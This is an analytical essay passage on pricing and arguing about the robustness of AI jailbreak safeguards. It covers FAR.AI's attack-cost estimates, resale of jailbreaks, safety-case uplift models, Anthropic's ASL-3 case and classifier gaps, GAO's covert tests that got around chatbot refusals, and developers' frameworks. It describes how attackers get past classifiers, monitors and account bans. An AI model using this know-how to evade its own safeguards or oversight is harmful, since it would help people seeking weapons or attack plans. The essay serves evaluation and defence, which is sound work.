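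Three automated graders scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a reply counted as a success only if it passed all three. Timm and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If that miss rate holds, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just above the 75% cut-off.

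In biology the graders missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and not count as universal. They can't be spread that evenly, because ten expert-guided variants passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The team also balanced most of its sample between apparent successes and failures, so the miss rate for a single strong jailbreak may be different. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than it looks.

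### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The averages in the table are what the team spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten variants of the same trick are not ten separate weaknesses. An appendix to the report therefore estimates what an attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. Slightly simplified, the formula is

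cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per find × redundancy.

The imagined attacker screens each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and tests the survivors on 95 more, for a total of 103. With 103 requests, the attacker has a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. If a share *s* of candidates survives the screen, the average candidate uses 8 + s × 95 queries. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and rises as they overlap.

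Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates survive the screen and one candidate in 50 is universal. The average candidate then uses 17.5 queries and costs $1.75, so finding the first universal one costs about $87.50, or $175 if the redundancy factor is 2. Without the screen, the $175 would rise to about $1,030.

Excluding biology, the real estimates run from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 instead of $206 for Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks because it uses the simple average. The post also gives a figure of $58, which is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. It says this bought an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak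 of Grok 4.5 in biology.

The formula would divide by zero where the team found no universal jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three and assume that the pool contained the equivalent of three. This gives the lower bound of $14,200 that they report for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for the other two models in biology.

This bound reflects the size of the test as much as the strength of the safeguard. Under the formula, it is one third of what the imagined attacker would pay to work through the whole pool, so a developer that wanted to claim $1 million would have to fund about $3 million of unsuccessful attacks. The published figure is the same for all four models, and for attackers with and without the screen, although their query prices and counts differ. It looks like a common ceiling for the whole test, and it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5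 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The formula estimates the average cost of a successful attack, not the minimum, although the report describes the result as what an attacker "will have to spend". In a random search, about 39% of attackers would succeed for less than half the average cost, and about 10% for less than a tenth of it. A threshold for deployment should therefore limit the chance that an attacker with a stated budget succeeds, rather than set only an average cost.

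### A standard that is easier to fail than to pass

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses. These attacks cost more per target but work better against strong safeguards. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the original papers had reported failure rates near zero. GPT-5.6 passed FAR.AI's test, although AI Frontiers reported a universal jailbreak for it.

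The price also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would have to build one or work by hand, which might cost far more than $58. An attacker who needs only one particular answer, though, can use a jailbreak that works on a single request, and FAR.AI doesn't estimate what those cost. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct. They cite work suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models noticeably less accurate, so the answers are probably about as accurate as the model's usual ones.

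These limits explain the design of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which requires that no known or easily discovered instance of these attacks reliably gets useful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing it is strong evidence of a weak safeguard, because one reliable jailbreak is enough to show the weakness and other companies already use defences that stop such attacks. Passing it shows only that a sample of 1,500 fixed variants, out of more than 100 million, did not work.

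Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted random search in biology but not in the other four domains. In The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave attributes this partly to companies starting with biology and to safeguards taking about a year to become ready for production. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from ordinary ones in biology than in chemistry. If this explanation is right, the failures in the other domains have more to do with priorities and time than with any technical barrier, and that is roughly the kind of failure a minimum standard should detect.

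FAR.AI also rates safeguards as weak if an attack costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. These ratings are useful for comparing models, but $5,000 is a small obstacle to anyone seriously planning a massacre.

The results quickly became outdated. The security company F5 runs a separate index, which in August agreed with FAR.AI in placing Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5 Labs, *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). But on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which covers newer models, Grok 4.7 is third. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These success rates can't be reliably converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures.

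### Prices in computing and tokens

Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead of dollars, because dollar prices change whenever a company changes its rates. Passing text through a model takes about 2 × *N* × *L* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *L* is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 4.2 trillion operations to process 300 tokens. The researchers add up the operations used by the attack, the target and the grader, and report the total at which the attack has succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests.

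The experiments tested three kinds of attack on ten small models that anyone can download, with up to ten tries per request. Success rates alone would have hidden large differences in how much computation the attacks needed. All three attacks eventually succeeded on every request against the base version of a model called Tulu 3, but the most demanding one used 59.3 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, while the least demanding used 9.2 trillion. More training did not always make a model harder to attack. The least demanding attack needed 52.4 trillion operations against Tulu 3 after its first stage of further training but only 25.7 trillion against the final version.

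The cost of the most expensive attack rose twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, which made the larger models look much safer. Much of that increase is an artefact of size, because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and so costs about 14 times as much to run. The cost of the cheapest attack rose only 2.8-fold. A rational attacker would use the cheapest attack that works, so a developer should report the cost of that attack. An average over several methods would give the developer credit for blocking attacks that nobody needs.

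Even the slowest runs took only about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. That would not deter anyone, so the method is better for comparing safeguards than for setting a threshold, at least for models of this size.

Adversarial Cost to Exploit (ACE), another 2026 benchmark, measures the dollar cost of the tokens an automated attacker uses to break an AI agent. Its makers report on HN Showcase that they tested six inexpensive models and that Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $10.21 to break on average, about ten times as much as any of the others. They want to use such figures to work out when an attack makes economic sense. An agent that costs $10 to break is worth attacking if it can move even modest sums of money.

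### Finding once and using many times

A jailbreak can be expensive to find but almost free to copy. If finding one costs $50,000 and 1,000 people share it, the cost works out to $50 per person. A finder with no use for the jailbreak could still sell it to those 1,000 people for $100 each and bring in $100,000, so it can be worth far more to the finder than to any one user. Gleave says that jailbreaks of the best-protected models are starting to resemble zero-days, the unknown software flaws that people hoard and sell.

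A developer therefore needs one threshold for the cost of discovery and another for the cost of repeat use. FAR.AI's prices cover only discovery. Evaluators who apply the Common Criteria to smart cards already score the two separately, giving some points for working out an attack and others for repeating it on another card. The Frontier Model Forum's new rating system for jailbreaks also grades ease of deployment separately from scope and the capability gained, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

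Repeating an attack can take almost no effort. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI publication, describes a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model that also worked, unchanged, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Attackers also teach one another. Gleave cites Cambridge research which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trained members in different cells to jailbreak language models.

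Better classifiers raise the cost of finding a jailbreak, while fast patching and account bans raise the cost of continuing to use a known one. Bans alone are weak because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without making customers prove who they are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each account requires a $200 deposit, the developer closes an account and keeps its deposit after ten harmful requests, and a weapon project needs 500 such requests. The attacker then loses $10,000 across 50 accounts, even if the jailbreak was free. An honest customer loses little, since the deposit pays for ordinary use. The calculation fails if the attacker can get all 500 answers before the first ban.

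### Attackers who do not seek profit

The deterrence condition works best for crimes such as fraud and theft, where *V* is a sum of money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may put no limit on *V*. Cost can still stop that person, but only if it exceeds their budget *B* of money, time and skill, so the relevant condition becomes *C* > *B*.

For the example assistant, suppose that attackers can spend $10,000 on each serious attempt to find a jailbreak, and that they do not share what they find. If they find jailbreaks at a constant average rate per dollar, the earlier calculation for hours of attack also works for money. To keep each attempt's chance of success to about 2%, the average cost of finding a jailbreak must be about $480,000, or 48 times the budget for an attempt. FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 is far too low to support such a claim, because about half of the attempts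 would succeed at that average cost.

This threshold depends on who the attackers are. Anthropic's policy on novel weapons is aimed at teams with millions of dollars, who could afford a jailbreak at any realistic price. The risk of being caught may matter more to them than the cost. A developer that uses cost as its criterion has to state which attacker budgets it covers, and rely on monitoring or withholding the capability for attackers with more money.

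### Falling prices

Better AI lowers the price of attacks. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes and $1.73 to solve a reverse-engineering problem that had taken an expert about 12 hours. Attackers can also use money in place of skill. The blogger dyb notes in *the escape had a price tag* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of a set of software flaws with a spending limit of about $2 per flaw, and 66.7% with a limit of about $45. These were hacking tasks rather than jailbreaks, but automated jailbreak searches use similar models and should benefit from the same improvements.

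A cost threshold needs an expiry date or a margin because attacks can become cheaper over time. If the price of an attack halves every six months (an invented rate), a safeguard that costs $480,000 to break today will cost $120,000 to break in a year and $30,000 in two. A developer that plans to sell the model for two years without improving the safeguard would need one that initially costs 16 times the threshold to break.

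The price of an attack does not have to keep falling, since developers can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. Gleave spent a decade arguing that attackers had the advantage in this field, but now thinks defenders can have it when the attacker needs long, detailed help from a language model. To get that help, the attacker has to keep the model answering through thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor. Gleave is less optimistic about requests with legitimate uses, which are common in cybersecurity.

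### The cheapest door

An attacker who can choose between models can pick the cheapest one to break that is good enough for the job. In July 2026 that could mean paying $58 to break Grok 4.5 instead of more than $14,200 to break Claude Fable 5. If Grok 4.5 could do everything the attacker needed, raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 to $1 million would have made no difference to them. Models with downloadable weights may be even cheaper to break, and Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

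The stronger safeguard still protects whatever the better model can do that models cheaper to break can't. For an attacker who needs that extra ability, *V* is the value of the extra ability alone. The most capable model therefore needs to be expensive to break, even when weaker models are cheap to break. A developer can't make its rivals' models more expensive to break, but a large customer might. FAR.AI suggests that governments require the Minimal Standard in public procurement, which would give companies whose models are cheapest to break a commercial reason to fix them. The requirement would have much less effect on a downloadable model whose developer does not sell to those governments.

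## Joining the evidence in a safety case

A failure rate, a number of hours or a price describes only the safeguard. The harm that gets past it also depends on how long attackers persist, what they could do without the model, and how fast the developer reacts to a new jailbreak. A safety case connects all of this in one written argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

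### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the parts of a safety case. The top-level claim is about the world, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". This claim is too broad to test directly, so the safety case breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

A safety case connects its evidence to its main claim mostly through two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each route to harm. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a testable one, so "criminals cannot get past the safeguard" becomes "the red team could not get past it". Each step needs a further claim to justify it, such as that the list of routes is complete or that the red team resembles the criminals.

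A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. Suppose ten testers spend a month trying to break the example assistant's safeguard and all fail. If the testers were mediocre, or the developer had switched the classifier off for some customers, the result is still true but no longer supports the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a defeater that applies to nearly all red-teaming: finding no problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had little time or access. Goemans and colleagues want safety case writers to write defeaters down, because each one shows where the case could fail.

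Their own template is an argument that a model is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. Once a model is strong enough to help, a developer can no longer use that argument and has to rely on safeguards instead.

### A case built on safeguards

Clymer and colleagues worked out what such a case could look like. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less expected harm than a threshold *T*. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument rests on three claims:

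- Helping novices along one specified route is the only way the assistant could push the risk above *T*.
- The risk from that route stays below *T* if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards do stay in place and keep working.

Most of the effort goes into the second claim, and it starts with a test of the safeguards.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project. The people who build the safeguards do not see the set, so they cannot tune the safeguards to it.
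2. A paid red team tries to get the requests answered. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, while members of the public earn money only for results. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), and testers may start with whichever requests look easiest.
3. The developer plots a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. It then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.
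4. A second red team tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, nobody is banned. The developer tells testers when they would have been, and adds time to their score. The second team finds out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

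For the example assistant, suppose a tester needs 10 days of work to get the requests answered and would have had ten accounts banned along the way. If each new account takes 5 days to obtain, evasion takes 10 + 50 = 60 days, with most of the delay coming from the bans rather than the classifiers.

### Turning delay into expected deaths

Two months sounds like a serious obstacle, but the number alone does not show whether the risk is below the limit. Clymer and colleagues convert it with an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, the damage per success, *D*, and the share of attempts that last for each length of time *t*, written f(t). They also estimate p_none(t), the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds without the assistant, and p_pre(t), the chance with an unguarded assistant. The chance with a guarded assistant is p_post(t). Risk without the assistant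 is then

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt,

and risk with the guarded assistant is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

The uplift is R_post − R_none. The paper's printed formula for R_none contains the unguarded curve, p_pre, which must be a slip because it contradicts the paper's definitions. With the figures used below, the printed formula would imply that the guarded assistant saves about six lives a year.

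The red team's results enter through p_post. If a novice makes *Q* requests per month with an unguarded assistant, then *r* requests take r/Q months. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) months, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who spends three months on the project and two getting around the safeguard has the same chance of success after five months as they would have had after three with an unguarded assistant.

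Take the example assistant again, with 20 attempts a year and 100 deaths per success. Suppose that 70% of attempts last one month, 25% last three months and 5% last a year, and that evasion takes two months. Suppose also that no attacker does worse than they would without the assistant, since they can always ignore it. All these figures are invented.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded | Added successes a year, guarded |
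|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 3 months | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.035 |

The one-month attackers give up before they get any help. The three-month attackers get one month of help, which leaves them no better off than working alone. The year-long attacker still gets ten months of help from the assistant, which gives a 4.5% chance of success.

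The safeguard cuts the uplift by almost two thirds, from 0.098 to 0.035 successes a year, and all of the remaining uplift comes from the most persistent 5% of attempts. The safety case still fails, because the remaining uplift amounts to 3.5 expected deaths a year against a budget of 0.2.

Doubling the delay to four months would reduce the figure only to about 2.5 deaths. To meet the budget, the year-long attacker's chance of success must fall to 1.2%. If the unguarded curve rises in a straight line from 1% at three months to 4.5% at ten, it reaches 1.2% at 3.4 months of help, so evasion has to take up the other 8.6 months of the year.

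No published test suggests that finding one jailbreak takes a skilled person nearly nine months. But E(r) is a running total, and it can grow if patching disables each jailbreak soon after the attacker starts using it, because they then have to find another. For the total to reach nearly nine months, the year-long attacker would need to spend about two and a half months searching for every month of help.

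Persistence also changes the earlier limit, which allowed at most 2% of serious attempts to defeat the safeguard. That limit assumed that the people who get through are average attackers. If they are all year-long attackers, each adds 4 expected deaths instead of about 0.5, and the limit falls to 0.25%, or one defeat every twenty years.

An average delay can also mislead. Suppose half of attackers find a working jailbreak at once and the other half need four months. The mean is still two months, but the added deaths rise from 3.5 to about 6.1, because some of the short attempts now get full help. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random quantity, and a developer that put only its mean into the model would underestimate the risk.

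They list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they think all can be made cautious. The most doubtful is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. If the assistant points out a mistake that a novice would never have noticed, the novice can complete a project that would otherwise have failed however much time they had.

### Testing after release

The developer in the example follows three rules. It does not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above *T*. It keeps the red team working after release, with a budget to look for jailbreaks online and on black markets, as real attackers would. If the estimate is heading above *T*, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

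Clymer and colleagues call the one-month correction period arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation. Attempts start at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers keep their progress and then advance as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. Because attempts take time to complete, the rate of successful attacks climbs gradually. With the paper's example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a correction within one month comes early enough.

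The three-month figure depends on those inputs and does not apply to jailbreaks in general. The simulation also assumes that a leaked jailbreak does not attract new attackers, which seems optimistic if the leak makes the news. The rule would not work for the example assistant, whose risk is above the limit on the first day.

The finished case has ten sub-claims at the bottom that need evidence of their own. Clymer and colleagues do not list defeaters for them, but it is not hard to think of some:

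| Sub-claim | Evidence in the example case | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The requests represent what attackers need | Expert assessment | The experts missed a route to harm |
| Red-teamers are more capable than novices | Hiring for skill, large rewards, no shares in the company | An expert privately gives novices a jailbreak |
| The test does not overstate the cost of bans | A second red team, plus expert adjustment | Stolen accounts are cheaper than the experts think |
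| The developer corrects problems within a month | A written procedure | Nobody notices the problem |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments | The developer leaves them off for some users |

### Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic made a similar argument about real products in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). ASL-3, a level of protection in the company's policy, required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy divided this into seven requirements, including red-teaming, rapid repair and vetting of trusted users.

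Anthropic did not set a numerical target, because it thought nobody could ground one in real statistics. It read the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone get and use such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. When it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak, and it saw its task as ending that. The company acknowledged that stricter readings of the standard were possible.

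The main red-team evidence came from the public demonstration, in which four of 339 people got answers to all eight questions. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three hours to get the eighth. These figures show that the classifiers were a real obstacle, but 33 hours is less than a week of full-time work, and a persistent attacker would surely spend that long. The argument therefore depends heavily on what happens after someone succeeds.

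Anthropic responded in part that a jailbroken model gives worse help. On seven of the eight questions, the winning answers earned 59% to 75% of an unguarded model's score for detail. On the remaining question, they scored slightly higher. Anthropic conceded that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which probably explains much of the gap.

Anthropic gathered more direct evidence in a small trial. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience, in three groups of eight, to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with an unguarded model did significantly better than the group with only internet search. The group with a guarded model and an expert's jailbreak did about as well as the search group. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks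 would give the same result.

The other part was how quickly Anthropic could repair its safeguards. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same exercise, so the result is weak evidence about a wholly new kind of attack, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months to address.

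The company argued that all this was sufficient by going through seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, from finding a jailbreak to stealing the model. It considered a publicly known universal jailbreak the most important, and forecast that an effective one would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It judged the other six unlikely.

That forecast is the closest the report comes to a failure rate. If risk rises in proportion to the time a jailbreak is available, the example assistant's risk budget allows a working jailbreak 2% of the time, or about a week a year. A jailbreak available one day in every five to ten would mean one to two expected deaths a year, five to ten times the budget. This comparison is crude, because short interruptions may ruin an attacker's long project, and patient attackers may save their questions for the days when a jailbreak works. But it shows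 that a forecast can sound reassuring and still imply more risk than a modest numerical limit allows.

The outcome was better than forecast. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak of these safeguards since their launch. Its bounty programme and outside testers had found some privately, and these took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, one of the measures in the original case, because the results were not useful enough to act on. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

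### Arguing for the answer one wants

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants to release the product. The standard example of where this can lead is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished a safety case the year before. According to the official review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" undermined it.

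Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review, later said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks had not been properly closed off or mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in the work, and few of them knew the document existed.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case method itself is the problem. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post to an engineers' mailing list, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, and that reviewers share this bias. Regulators also need enough expertise to judge whatever argument a company makes. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, while the United States had roughly 60 for 3,500 installations. Leveson pointed out that civil aviation, which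 has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules instead, and that nobody had produced good evidence that safety cases work better.

These objections are serious, and even supporters of the method accept some of them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence was among the authorities that reviewed and rejected risk cases.

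Paying someone to prove the author wrong would probably have achieved more than a new name. Clymer and colleagues do this in their tests by rewarding red-teamers for the risk they demonstrate. A developer could likewise pay outsiders for each defeater they find in the document. Independent review can change a verdict. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different part of the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with power to request an outside review had not done so for the next report, in August.

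Feakins and colleagues also criticize most AI safety cases for starting only when the model is finished and then arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. For misuse, an AI developer could start the case before training, for example by recording what dangerous material it removed from the data. Removing that material would leave less for a jailbreak to extract.

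### Numbers that look firmer than they are

Goemans and colleagues chose to state their threshold in words because, they argue, tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that the field does not yet have. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. The methods' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. The uplift model has the same problem, since nobody has checked it against real attacks.

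A safety case can be weak overall even when confidence in each part is high. If each of the ten sub-claims had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. If any sub-claim is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though disaster does not necessarily follow. Six of the ten also rely at least partly on expert judgement, so the equations are only as reliable as that judgement.

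Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, if people treat its output with caution. The example assistant supports their view. A safeguard that delays attackers by two months and removes most of the added risk would surely count as a "significant obstacle", and it could easily have passed in a case written in words. Under the model, it fails by a factor of 17. For it to pass, year-long attempts would have to occur about once every 17 years instead of every year, or each successful attack would have to kill about 6 people instead of 100. An expert can judge whether either condition is believable.

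If the safeguard had passed under the model by a margin of 20%, the result would be much less trustworthy, since a small change in any input could reverse it. The numbers are most useful for finding what the decision depends on. Anthropic's reading of its own standard gives outsiders less to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the company's policy at 10% for numerical targets on deployment safeguards, because the policy mentioned a high detection rate without giving a figure.

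### Layers that fail together

If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in 1,000, gets through. If each layer still misses 10% overall but 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, about 1.1% get through, or about eleven times as many. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Shared weaknesses are likely when one company trains several classifiers on similar data. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that many known jailbreaks of its system exploited "overlapping weaknesses". The company saw this as an advantage because a patch for one jailbreak may also stop others that nobody has found. That is fair, but the overlap helps attackers until the patch arrives.

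Clymer and colleagues avoid much of the problem by having the red team attack everything except bans at once, but the separate test of bans still needs care. In the invented example, bans accounted for 50 of the 60 days. A jailbreak that also hid the conversation from the monitor would trigger no bans, so evasion would take only 10 days. Assuming the success curves are straight lines between the stated points, added deaths would rise from 3.5 to about 8.5 a year, close to the 9.8 with no safeguard. A developer should therefore record how many bans each successful jailbreak would have triggered, rather than apply an average to all of them.

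Layers can also fail together for administrative reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Near the end of that period, the published version of the February report, which Anthropic had partly redacted, listed exemptions for one large life-sciences company, a product for cleared government users and a few hundred others.

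Thousands of hours of red-teaming had no bearing on those exchanges because the safeguards the red team had tested were not in place. The safety case failed on its most mundane claim, that the safeguards stay in place, which is also among the easiest to check. A developer can send the same forbidden test prompts through every product and platform each day and see whether anything blocks them. By February, Anthropic was regularly running tests of this kind on its own service and two cloud platforms, but such tests can find gaps only in what they cover.

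### Harms that need little help

The argument from delay assumes that attackers need the model for weeks. Clymer and colleagues count only projects of more than two weeks as attempts and leave faster harms as an open problem. Anthropic similarly expected that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and admitted that its protection was weaker if a short exchange was enough. It was unsure whether someone could get a good plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

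For some attacks, one session may be enough. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each platform produced a viable plan in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans were for bombings and two were for attacks on the electricity grid. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques.

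The result shows that a one-month correction rule would be useless for some harms. In the uplift model, a delay of 12 hours barely changes the success curve. This does not refute Anthropic's case, because these attacks are very different from making a biological weapon. A developer worried about these attacks needs a separate case, which might argue that the plan adds little to what people can already find, or that the safeguard almost never fails during an attacker's first evening of trying. If the developer can support neither claim, it has to keep the capability away from the general public.

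## What companies and laws now require

A safety case has to argue that a system meets some standard, and so far AI companies have mostly written these standards themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. None of the published rules specifies how often a safeguard may fail.

### What the companies promise

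Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This will probably require safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". The policy does not define "strong", "significantly" or "reliably" numerically, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations regardless of what others do.

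For its own products, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, bounties and controls on who gets exemptions. This minimum rules out weaker classifiers, but attackers' tools improve, so a classifier that only matched the original would probably become easier to break each year.

The company has written numerical criteria for capabilities but not for safeguards. For example, it will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

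The commitment on absolute risk that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was stricter on paper. GovAI recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy put no number on "acceptable", so outsiders could hardly have checked that promise, but it obliged the company to stop in some circumstances.

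Anthropic's obligations now depend partly on those rivals. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay release until it has the strong argument, but only while the lead lasts. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match them, delaying release if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better measure at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay. No clause expressly lowers Anthropic's standard when a competitor lowers its own, but the company may justify a release partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's.

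The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars deployment of very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* noted. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are real constraints, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

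OpenAI attaches no probability to the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and its definition of severe harm specifies only how bad the outcome has to be. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI's earlier rule sounded firmer. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

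The framework may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it as the company's Astra model neared Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards but did not ban release, so the decision still depended on which safeguards count as sufficient.

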